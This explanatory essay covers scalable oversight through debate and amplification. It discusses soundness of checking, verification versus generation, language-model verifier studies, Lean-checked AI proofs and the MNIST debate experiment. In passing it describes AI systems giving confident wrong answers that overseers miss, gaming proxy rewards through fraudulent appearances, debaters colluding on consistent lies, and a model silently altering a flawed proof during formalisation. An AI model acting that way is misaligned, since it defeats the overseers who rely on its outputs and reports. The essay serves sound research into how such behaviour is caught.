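# Checking the outputs of debate and amplification when no human can read all the supporting information

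## The problem: an answer that rests on more than its judge can read

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot fully check on their own. Debate and amplification are two proposals from 2018 for solving it. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides which is right. In amplification, a person answers a large question by splitting it into smaller ones and passing those to AI systems. Either way, the person sees only a fraction of the material behind the final answer, and both methods depend on that fraction being enough for a sound judgment.

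*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model receives hundreds of pages of a company's records and has to determine which laws the company violated. The model outputs only a yes or no for each law, and someone must then decide whether to believe those answers. A legal expert could read all the records, but Guan and colleagues consider this unreasonably expensive, especially if it yields only a single label for training the model.

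The *supporting information* for an answer is everything its truth depends on. Here that means the records, the text of the laws, and the intermediate findings that connect them, such as "this shipment needed a licence" or "the licence had lapsed by March". The *judge* is the person who accepts or rejects the answer after seeing part of the supporting information. In many experiments, a weaker model acts as the judge.

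### Too long, too hard, too expensive

Either the input or the answer can be too long for the judge to read. In the records case, the input is long and the answer is short. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers the reverse, a model that drafts a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right by human judgment. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had already listed examples of both: a question that comes with a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky or the whole internet attached, and a hundred-page answer about quantitative easing.

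The supporting information can also be too difficult for the judge to understand. A reader with a free month could get through all of the company's records and still not recognise that a chain of transfers between subsidiaries amounts to an offence. In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at human level, and expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and overseer widens. One of their examples of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers it knows are wrong, but that humans do not find fault with when they check them.

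Cost per answer is also a problem. A regulator might well pay an expert to read one company's file for an important case, but nobody will pay for thousands of such readings to produce training labels, even if the expert has the time and knowledge to do them correctly. Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the human verdicts, so that people judge only some of the cases.

In practice, length and difficulty are hard to separate, because cutting down what a judge has to read can leave a shorter but harder task. Irving and colleagues imagine a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge can now skip the preceding 1,728 pages but doesn't know what most of the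 words in the lemma mean. The debaters have to keep narrowing the dispute until it comes down to an inference that a person can check by its form alone. Irving and colleagues admit that this should make readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a step that looks logical but isn't. They also describe a debate 100 statements long in which the judge can follow only three at a time, and may lose track of the argument even though each statement can be checked.

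### The two proposals

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in May 2018. They noted that people can teach a machine some tasks by demonstration, and others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, only by saying which attempt looks better. On harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice unaided. A second system could point out the flaws, but its criticisms may have flaws too, and so on. Irving and colleagues turned this regress into a game. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then picks as the winner the system that gave the most true, useful information. According to the post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), when the full reasoning is too large to show, the debaters can narrow their disagreement to simpler and simpler factual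 claims until they reach one that the judge can settle directly. In the records case, one system might say that the company broke the export law and point to an invoice on page 212, and the other might point to a licence on page 340, so the judge would read only those two pages.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), published in October of the same year, describes amplification, a method for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, which one person can neither perform nor judge. The person gets several copies of the current model as assistants, thinks of useful subquestions for them to answer, and combines their answers into an answer to the original question. The model then learns to produce that combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant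 for the next, slightly harder question. At the start, the model's answers are random and the person does all the work. The model has something to learn from as long as the person and the copies together do somewhat better than a single copy.

Christiano and colleagues also saw that the person need not read the source material. Given a hundred-page design document and a question about its largest risks, the person can often split the question without seeing the whole document, and keep splitting until each piece depends on an isolated fact. For example, "Did the company break the export law?" becomes "Which shipments went abroad?", "Which of those needed a licence?" and "Which had one?", and eventually a question about a single page. The hope that people can do this rests more on an argument from how human organisations work than on evidence. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written algorithm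 split the questions for five artificial puzzles, and Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

A debate follows only the line of argument the debaters disagree about, so the judge never sees the rest. In amplification, copies of the model work through every piece of the question, but the person at the top sees only the answers to the top-level subquestions and trusts the work behind them.

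The judge's verdict can be used to train a model or to help someone decide whether to rely on a particular answer. In training, the verdict becomes a reward or, in amplification, a target for the model to imitate. Training needs a great many of these verdicts. Even on toy puzzles, Christiano and colleagues report that direct supervised learning took tens of millions of examples. Irving and colleagues designed debate for training, and the trained model can then answer without a debate. But a regulator deciding whether to open a case against the company has to judge one particular answer, and good verdicts during training don't settle whether to rely on it. OpenAI was explicit that debate provides a training signal for complex goals but no guarantee against unfamiliar or hostile inputs, so a cautious regulator would want a fresh check on the answer. Shah and colleagues plan for the same gap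 by combining better oversight during training with monitoring and access controls around the deployed model, in case the training has failed.

### What verifying an unread answer means

Computer scientists describe checks of this kind in precise terms taken from the study of interactive proofs. An interactive proof is a protocol in which a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weak *verifier* that a claim is true. The prover corresponds to the AI system, and the verifier is a mathematical model of the judge, with fixed limits on its time and on how much it reads.

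*Completeness* is the guarantee that the verifier accepts a true answer when the prover defends it properly. *Soundness* is the guarantee that the verifier rejects a false answer with high probability, whatever the prover does. Write $V$ for the verifier, $P$ for the honest prover and $P^*$ for an arbitrary one. In the version that Guan and colleagues prove for their own protocol, the two conditions are

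$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } P\text{'s answer}] = 1 \quad \text{if the answer is correct,}$$

$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } P^*\text{'s answer}] \le \tfrac{1}{3} \quad \text{for every } P^*, \text{ if the answer is wrong.}$$

The verifier can reduce an error probability of one third by repeating the protocol with fresh random choices and accepting only if every run succeeds. After ten runs, it accepts a false answer with probability at most $3^{-10}$, or about one in 59,000.

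The probabilities in these formulas come from the verifier's own random choices, such as which page to open, not from averaging over many answers. Soundness has to hold for each false answer separately, against every way of defending it. A judge who is right about 95% of the answers in a test set may therefore have no soundness at all, if a prover can work out which arguments fool that judge and use only those. Chen and colleagues distinguish protocols that are sound against any prover from protocols that are sound only against provers with realistic computing power.

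The third quantity is the *judge's workload*. Guan and colleagues count the verifier's running time and the number of questions it puts to an *oracle*, a black box that stands for human judgement or a database and answers one question at a time. Both should be far lower than if the verifier did the whole computation itself. For the company's records, the workload is the number of pages someone opens and the number of questions a lawyer has to answer.

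Completeness, soundness and low effort for the judge matter together, because any two are easy to get without the third. A judge who accepts every answer achieves completeness, and one who rejects every answer achieves soundness, without reading anything. Reading the entire file is complete and sound if the judge understands it, but it requires all the work the judge was trying to avoid.

Nobody can prove such bounds for a human judge. An experiment can estimate how often judges accept true answers and how often they accept false answers defended in the ways the experimenters tried, but it can't show that a bound holds for every $P^*$.

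### Why a persuasive summary is not enough

A judge who reads only the model's summary of its reasons can't reliably tell a true answer from a false one. Suppose the model claims that a company broke no export law, and supports this with two fluent pages on what the company ships, who approves the shipments and how the compliance office works. The same answer and summary could be given for two companies whose records are identical except that the second company's file also contains an invoice for an unlicensed shipment. The judge would then accept the answer with the same probability in both cases. If that probability is 1, the judge always accepts the false answer about the second company. If it is at most one third, the judge rejects the true answer about the first company at least two times in three. Reading the summary more carefully doesn't help, because it doesn't mention the invoice.

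Using such summaries in training probably makes the problem worse. Christiano and colleagues warn about systems that optimise hard for a measurable stand-in for the real goal. In their example, an agent can raise user-reported satisfaction by keeping up fraudulent appearances. Rewarding a system for summaries that judges find convincing creates the same incentive.

Page references help somewhat. If the model answers "yes, the company broke the export law" and cites page 212, the judge can read that page, although a licence elsewhere in the file might disprove what it seems to show. A model that answers "no" has no page to cite, because that answer depends on what is missing from all the pages. If one invoice in a 400-page file is incriminating, a judge who opens ten pages at random has only a 2.5% chance of finding it. More generally, as Chen and colleagues point out, when a result depends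 on every one of a large number of judgements being correct, a verifier would have to check them all. But an opponent who knows the file and wants to win would go straight to the invoice.

### What a partial check relies on

A judge who reads two pages out of 400 and gets the verdict right has relied on several things being true. First, the question must divide into pieces small enough to judge. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that people given a piece of a task can name its smaller components, and that they can do the smallest pieces, such as saying whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. The judgments on those pieces must also combine into an answer. Whether a director knew about the shipments may depend on forty emails, none of them decisive. Irving and colleagues think debate works well when a rule as simple as addition can combine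 the separate considerations, but they are unsure about other cases.

If the answer is wrong, someone also has to be able to find the error. Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they treat as an empirical claim that may vary by setting. Chen and colleagues doubt it is safe to assume that the two systems are equally able and that one is truthful. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the systems deserves trust. Even a truthful opponent may fail, because the flaw in some bad arguments is extremely hard to locate.

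The judge has to get the small steps right. OpenAI concedes that people may be poor judges, either because even the simplest disputed fact is too hard for them to judge or because they believe what they want to believe. One form of the second problem is what psychologists call belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's prior beliefs. An investigator who is already sure that the company is crooked may dismiss a valid licence.

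Finally, what the judge sees has to be authentic. Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of a large file, but they write, "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie." Their example is a coin toss, which two debaters can't usefully argue about if nobody ever reveals the coin. In the records case, the judge needs a way to fetch page 212 from the company's original records, without relying on a debater's copy, to be sure the invoice is unaltered.

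## In which senses checking is easier than producing

People who work on scalable oversight often sum up their hopes in the slogan "verification is easier than generation". The slogan runs together at least five claims, and some of them can hold while others fail. In the records case they look like this:

- Checking a proof is easier than finding it. Someone hands the judge a step-by-step argument that the company broke the export law, and the judge goes through the steps.
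- Judging a proposed answer is easier than inventing one. The judge gets a bare "yes, it broke the law", with no argument, and has to decide whether that is right.
- Comparing two answers is easier than producing either. The judge has two reports on the company and picks the better one.
- Refuting a false claim is easier than making it. One system claims that the company had every licence it needed, and another looks for a shipment without one.
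- A judge who is weaker and less informed than the system can still do the checking, judging, comparing or refuting.

Debate relies on the opposing debater, who is about as capable as the first, to find the flaw in a false claim. The judge, who may be far less capable than either, doesn't have to tell a right answer from a wrong one unaided, but does have to recognise the flaw once someone points it out. The judge also compares the two cases, but this only helps if one of them is right, because if both are wrong the judge can at best pick the less wrong one.

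In amplification, the person mostly produces answers, but someone must also check whether the sub-answers support the final answer. This amounts to checking a proof whose steps the assistants worked out, and the person at the top must do it while knowing less than the assistants do collectively.

### P, NP and problems that are easy to check by definition

Computer scientists have a precise version of the claim about proofs. Call a procedure fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast procedure can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a fast procedure can check. In symbols, a problem $L$ is in NP if there are a fast checker $V$ and a polynomial $q$ such that

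$$x \in L \iff \text{some certificate } w \text{ with } |w| \le q(|x|) \text{ makes } V(x, w) = 1,$$

where $x$ is the question and $|x|$ its length.

Suppose an auditor has 60 invoices and wants to know whether some of them add up to exactly the amount missing from an account. There are $2^{60}$ possible selections, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 36,000 years. If someone hands over the right selection, the auditor can confirm it with at most 59 additions. There are faster methods than trying every selection, but nobody knows one that is fast for every set of invoices.

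Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that for some problems checking a proposed solution is fast but finding one is not. Nobody has proved this, and the size of the gap is also uncertain. On 26 October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow some of these searches must be. If the disproof holds up, some searches may be faster than people had assumed, though P and NP could still differ.

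The definition of NP also guarantees a short certificate only for "yes" answers. If no selection of invoices adds up to the missing amount, the auditor has no short proof of that, just as a system that finds no offence has no page to cite.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that the slogan gets its appeal from a biased choice of examples. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief that P and NP differ supports a much weaker claim, that among problems where checking is easy, checking is easier than solving. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop instead of running forever. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it halts.

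The comparison is a little unfair, because the writer can choose which program to write, while the checker must handle any program. A better example is a number that is the product of two primes. Anyone with a computer can pick two 300-digit primes and multiply them, but a person who sees only the 600-digit product has no known practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also supplies the primes, checking is easy. The difficulty came from the information the producer withheld, and a judge can often demand such information, for example by asking a system to cite page 212 along with its "yes".

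### Rejecting whatever the judge cannot confirm

Christiano, who co-wrote both of the 2018 proposals, replied to Wentworth that someone who delegates work doesn't have to settle every borderline case. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one of 6.0000001 inches, you would need very precise instruments and a definition of "tall" to check it, but you can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, a judge who wants a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops when it finds one, and the judge can then ask for one that more obviously halts.

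Others answered that the judge doesn't need a procedure that works on all programs, because the judge only has to check the particular program or plan submitted. On this view, the halting example matters only if some particular program is easy to write and hard to confirm. But if the system behind the program is trying to deceive the judge, it will pick whatever this judge handles worst. The judge then needs a method that works on anything the system might submit, which is what soundness requires.

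How much we lose by rejecting answers we can't check depends on whether right answers are available in a checkable form. For programs, they usually are. A program that uses only loops with a fixed number of rounds obviously halts, and such programs can do a great deal of everyday work. Some websites similarly restrict users to a simple markup language for comments, because it is hard to be sure that a piece of raw HTML is harmless.

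Rejecting every answer that can't be confirmed has a much bigger downside in the records case, because nobody can reduce a finding of innocence to a page or two. A regulator who does this will catch some guilty companies but never clear an innocent one. The checking stays sound, but it is incomplete for findings of innocence.

Rejection doesn't help when a dangerous output looks fine, because the judge must have some doubt before sending it back. A code reviewer who can't follow a function will ask the programmer to simplify it, and little harm is done. The danger is that the reviewer will approve a harmful function because they wrongly believe they understand it.

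Christiano answers that someone else can point out the flaw. Even when it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, confirming a correct report of one may be easy, and AI systems can write the reports. He looked at entries from the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the attack fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

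Wentworth finds this weak evidence, since people would mostly miss the flaws that are hard to confirm, however common they were. He cites juries, which he considers very unreliable even though lawyers on both sides try to expose each other's mistakes. Juries may err for other reasons. Christiano responds that people can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, in cases where the truth eventually comes out, for instance when someone carries out the attack.

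Christiano seems right that one can investigate this question, and his version of the claim is the one debate needs. But the claim requires both that critics find flaws and that people recognise those flaws when shown them. The contest suggests that people can recognise flaws, but it provides little evidence of how often critics will find them. In some long arguments for false answers, neither debater can find the error with reasonable effort.

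### Code from a contractor

Wentworth gives a more ordinary example. Someone building an app pays a contractor to write part of it and gets back a large chunk of code in C, a language where small mistakes in handling memory can let an attacker in. The customer wants to know whether the code does what they want and whether it has security holes.

A customer can easily check part of what an app does by logging in, sending a message and deleting it, all without reading any code. But a security hole may sit on a single line and have no effect in normal use. Suppose one line out of 20,000 fails to check the length of a user's name. An attacker needs only that line, while a customer who wants to rule out attacks has to consider all 20,000.

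A second system, acting as an opponent, can change this by reporting the hole and supplying a 300-character name that crashes the app. The customer can settle the dispute by typing in the name and seeing the app crash, even without knowing any C. Here, refuting a false claim of safety is much easier than defending it. Once the contractor has fixed the line, though, the customer knows only that this particular hole is gone. The opponent can keep finding holes for the contractor to fix, but an end to the reports is reassuring only if the opponent would have found any hole that remained.

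The other difficulty is that the customer may never have written down what they want. For example, the app might keep deleted messages for ninety days. Every line does what the contractor intended, and no test fails, because nobody thought to test for this. The customer might be glad of the backup or horrified by it. Software tools can prove that a program meets a specification, but someone first has to write the specification in a formal language. Wentworth expects that to take at least as much work as writing the code, even for a customer who understands what they want.

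An opponent can help here too, by asking whether the customer knows that the app keeps deleted messages. The customer can answer that question even if they never stated a wish about deleted messages. This works only for wishes the opponent thinks to ask about, and a non-expert customer has no good way of telling which questions are missing.

For someone who can program, writing the code may well be easier than checking it. A programmer can stick to techniques they understand, while a reviewer has to make sense of whatever the contractor sent.

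### Measurements on language models

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models check each other's answers, using 14 open models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every model was both a generator, which solves problems, and a verifier, which reads a solution, reasons about it and labels it "correct" or "incorrect". The test used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language, all with known answers. Each generator attempted each problem 64 times, and the verifiers judged eight of those attempts, half of them right and half wrong where possible.

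The study scores a verifier $V$ on two rates:

$$\text{TPR} = \Pr[V \text{ accepts} \mid \text{the answer is right}], \qquad \text{TNR} = \Pr[V \text{ rejects} \mid \text{the answer is wrong}].$$

These resemble completeness and soundness, but they are averages over the answers the generators happened to give, and none of those answers was designed to fool anyone.

Verifiers accepted correct solutions more often on easier problems, but their success at catching wrong ones showed no clear trend with difficulty. Case studies suggest this is because verifiers tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are judging. On a hard problem their own answer is more likely to be wrong, so they are more likely to reject a correct one. A verifier that works this way has to solve the problem itself, so it gains nothing even if checking is easier than producing. Rejecting whatever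 the verifier can't confirm also discards more correct answers on hard problems, where people most need help.

How often verifiers caught errors depended heavily on the strength of the generator. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the largest models in the study, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. If it accepts 95% of right answers and half the answers it sees are wrong, then about 25% of the answers it accepts from the weaker model are wrong, and about 47% of those from the stronger one. Accepting every answer would give 50%. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves, which a verifier can detect. Strong models tend to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it.

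On problems of medium difficulty, a verifier's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. On hard problems in ordinary-language reasoning, verifiers did worse than guessing.

Checking still helped weaker generators. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Gemma2 models on fairly easy mathematics problems, the gap between the smaller and the larger model shrank from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points. Filtering helped strong generators much less, and replacing a small verifier with GPT-4o made little difference for them.

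The models in this study are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages matter less than the direction of the result. Scalable oversight is needed for strong generators, whose errors these verifiers missed. This is evidence against the hope that a weaker judge can assess a finished solution without help. It is much weaker evidence against debate, because these verifiers had no opponent to point out errors. The study also scores only the final verdict, so a verifier that rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason is still scored as correct. A debater has to name the actual flaw in terms the judge can follow.

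### Proofs that a machine checks

In mathematics, a judge can hand most of the checking to a machine. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, or whether they were clever or honest. This is the purest form of the claim that proofs are easier to check than to produce, and it was tested on a very large scale in 2026.

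On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

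People can't read at that rate. Many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, and some are hard to read at any speed. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper about one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

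The Lean versions are no easier to read. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and found that 40% of the proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib, Lean's main library. This padding causes no problem for the computer that checks the proofs.

A person still has to read the formal statement of the theorem, including the definitions it uses, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement is the intended one. If the theorem's assumptions contradict each other, for example, anything follows from them, and Lean will accept a proof of a theorem that never applies to anything. Someone also has to check that the code uses no extra axioms and no "sorry", the keyword that lets an author skip a step. These checks still require far less reading than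 the full proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 in a 249-page document, each with a formal proof. A reader who only wants to know whether the results are true can concentrate on their statements and definitions.

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct, however. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, with both a written proof and a Lean version. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

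Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean code and found that they don't match. For instance, one lemma in the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, and so proves something weaker by a different route. Bastounis et al. claim that the Lean code gives no assurance that the written proof is right, but not that the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

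An example in the same paper shows how this can happen. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a true statement, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0$ whenever $x \ge -1$, and a bad proof that wrongly factorises the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. They asked it to write this argument in Lean. The model silently corrected the factors to $(x-1)^2(x+1)$ and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the original argument was sound.

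Whether this matters depends on what the judge wants. If the judge only wants to know whether the theorem is true, the Lean proof is enough. But if others want to build on a lemma in the paper, or if the verdict is used to reward a model for its written reasoning, the judge needs to know that the paper itself is right. Bastounis and colleagues show that translating mathematical prose faithfully is in general harder than the halting problem. As with Wentworth's example, this limits what one procedure can do for every text, but a particular paper may be easy to compare with its code.

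Most of the October manuscripts lacked even this much support. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The share is lower when counted by paper. The Economist, as quoted in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), put the number of papers with Lean code at 127.

Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them. The other two depended on that paper. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), all three came from the group without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the problems, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credits an internal audit. Whoever found the sign error refuted a long argument quickly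 by identifying one wrong sign. That fits the claim that refuting is easier than defending something false, though the errors that people find in a day are presumably the easy ones.

Mathematicians have to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, and says in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) that seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof. Later in October OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, but held back the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. The committee said it would like to be convinced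 that the proof is correct before releasing it.

Lean can't do the same for the company's records. Someone would have to define "export", "licence" and "knowingly" in a formal language, and a judge would have to agree that the definitions capture the law. The app customer's unwritten specification posed the same problem. Even with agreed definitions, no proof can show that the invoices are genuine. The judge has to rely on people or models to assess the individual steps, and on something other than a proof checker to decide which steps to look at.

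## How debate lets a judge read one path through a large argument

In debate, the two systems together choose which steps the judge looks at. Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see the question and each state an answer. They may give the same answer, but here Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Then Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one has nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind, or until they run out of turns. The judge then picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater can gain only at the other's expense.

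Most of the relevant information never comes up, including Bali's beaches and the pleasant Alaskan summer. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, even if Hawaii is better than both Alaska and Bali. If she tries, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues care about how debaters behave once training has taught them to use their best arguments, and a debater who expects to lose with Alaska has an incentive to open with Hawaii. The rule would be silly between friends, who haven't been trained this way.

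A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points. In competitive debating, people lose marks for leaving arguments unanswered, so they have to address every one. Here, Bob can ignore nine good points and win by showing that the tenth was misleading. Irving and colleagues suspect that judges will find this unintuitive. A judge who was moved by one of Alice's points may still want to believe her after Bob has refuted a duller one.

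### Why one path can be enough

The full case for an answer is a tree of claims, objections, replies to the objections and so on. If every statement allowed ten sensible replies, a debate of ten statements could take ten billion different paths through the tree, and the judge reads only one of them.

Suppose Alice says that the company had a valid licence for each of the 300 shipments it sent abroad. If that is false, at least one shipment lacked a valid licence, and Bob can name it, say shipment 118. Alice answers that the licence on page 340 covers it. Bob replies that this licence expired in March and the goods left in April. The judge now has to compare two dates. If Alice's claim is true, she can produce a valid licence for whichever shipment Bob picks. So if shipment 118 turns out to be fine, the judge also has evidence that the other 299 were licensed, because Bob would have picked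 an unlicensed shipment if there had been one.

That inference depends on Bob knowing where the error is. In a dispute that takes 40 steps to narrow down, Alice might make two sub-claims at each step, one of them false. If Bob picks the false one 90% of the time, he follows the error to the end in only about 1.5% of debates. If he picks it 99% of the time, he does so in about two thirds. After a single wrong choice, Alice is defending a true claim and will win, even though her original answer was false.

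Alice has to play well too, because she can lose with a true answer if she supports it with a false sub-claim. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both debaters so that they are about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice might lie in ways that Bob can't refute. The judge has to answer the last small question correctly and recognise whether the sub-claims together establish the claim above them.

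Bob must also want to win. If he gains by keeping quiet, the judge can learn nothing from his silence about the other 299 shipments. Irving and colleagues reject the alternative of rewarding both debaters when both are honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, and the debaters could agree on lies that sound consistent.

Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, yet an amateur who watches two professionals play a single game can count the score and get some idea of who is better, even if they can't assess any of the moves. The score is only evidence, and it would be weak evidence if the players were beginners.

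Some disputes can't be settled in the allotted turns, however well both sides play. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who says so and can defend the claim. Alice might claim that a game position can't be resolved in 100 moves, then try to prolong the game while Bob tries to finish quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that she was wrong. Debaters could learn to plead ignorance about everything. People would notice if that made debate useless, but they might not notice when Alice should have admitted ignorance on a particular question and didn't.

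### What more rounds let a judge decide

To see how much a debate can add to a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a procedure $H$ that runs in polynomial time, as the class P requires, and ask which questions $q$ $H$ can settle if both debaters play perfectly.

With no help, the procedure can answer the questions in P, such as what the company's invoices add up to.

If Alice may make one statement $x$, the judge can settle the questions in NP, with her statement as the certificate.

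If Bob may then reply once with a statement $y$, the judge can settle questions of the form

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

or in words, "Alice can say something to which Bob has no good reply." Computer scientists call this class the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*. Suppose the company ships through 30 ports and wants a delivery schedule that keeps every order on time whichever of them close. There are about a billion combinations of closures, so checking a schedule against all of them would take a long time. In a debate, Alice proposes a schedule, Bob names the combination that he thinks will break it, and the judge checks that one case.

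Each further round adds another "there is a statement such that" or "for every reply", and moves the judge up one level. If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can settle every problem in *PSPACE*. A computer can solve these problems with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, though it may have to run for an exponentially long time. These results are much older than AI debate. In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker credits the result for a fixed number of rounds to Stockmeyer and Wrathall, and the PSPACE result to Chandra and Stockmeyer, all in 1976.

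Debates can't solve problems outside PSPACE. A computer can find the winner of a debate by trying every possible statement and backtracking, and it only needs to store the line of debate it is currently exploring.

The other direction relies on repeated halving. Say the question is how many primes there are below $2^{40}$ (about 1.1 trillion). Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is false, at least one of the counts is false too, and Bob points to a false one. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after 40 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge has done 40 additions and one primality test. If Alice told the truth about the total, she can answer truthfully throughout, and Bob cannot win.

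The same method works for a long computation. Alice states what the computer's memory contained at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they keep halving until only one step is left. Irving and colleagues argue that long arguments are long mostly because they branch, and that even a strictly sequential one can become a shallow tree if someone states the midpoint first.

Halving fails when the process involves chance. If Alice simulates a thousand coin tosses and reports a thousand heads, no single toss is wrong, so Bob has no step to point to. He could object to the total, but Irving and colleagues doubt that every misleading simulation can be caught this way, and they leave the problem open.

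"AI safety via debate" treats the comparison with complexity classes as an analogy, and doesn't expect any trained system to solve every problem in PSPACE. The analogy suggests that a weak judge need not be what limits debate, but this holds only if Bob can tell which half of a trillion numbers contains the miscount.

### The digit experiment

The 2018 paper includes one experiment with machine debaters, which uses MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge is an image classifier that sees only four or six pixels of each image. Irving and colleagues trained it beforehand on randomly chosen nonblack pixels, because the digits are white on a black background. The two debaters see the whole image. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they take turns revealing a pixel to the judge. They choose which pixel to show but can't misreport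 it. OpenAI presented the full image as a stand-in for more information than a human could take in, and each pixel as a stand-in for a point made in conversation.

The debaters didn't have to learn anything. Before each move they ran a search with 10,000 simulated continuations, and they could consult the judge itself to see how it would react. Irving and colleagues ran the game in two versions. In one, the liar commits to a particular wrong digit at the start, and the judge chooses between that and the correct digit. In the other, the judge chooses among all ten digits, and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong one. The percentages show how often the judge chose correctly, averaged over who moved first:

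| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar need not commit | Debate, liar commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column overstates the benefit of choosing pixels by debate, because the judge there chooses between only two digits, while with random pixels it had to choose among ten. This difference is partly offset because Irving and colleagues played all nine possible lies for each image and counted a loss if any of them succeeded. They don't report how well the judge would do with random pixels and only two digits to choose from. The middle column is the closer comparison, with gains of 11.5 and 15 percentage points.

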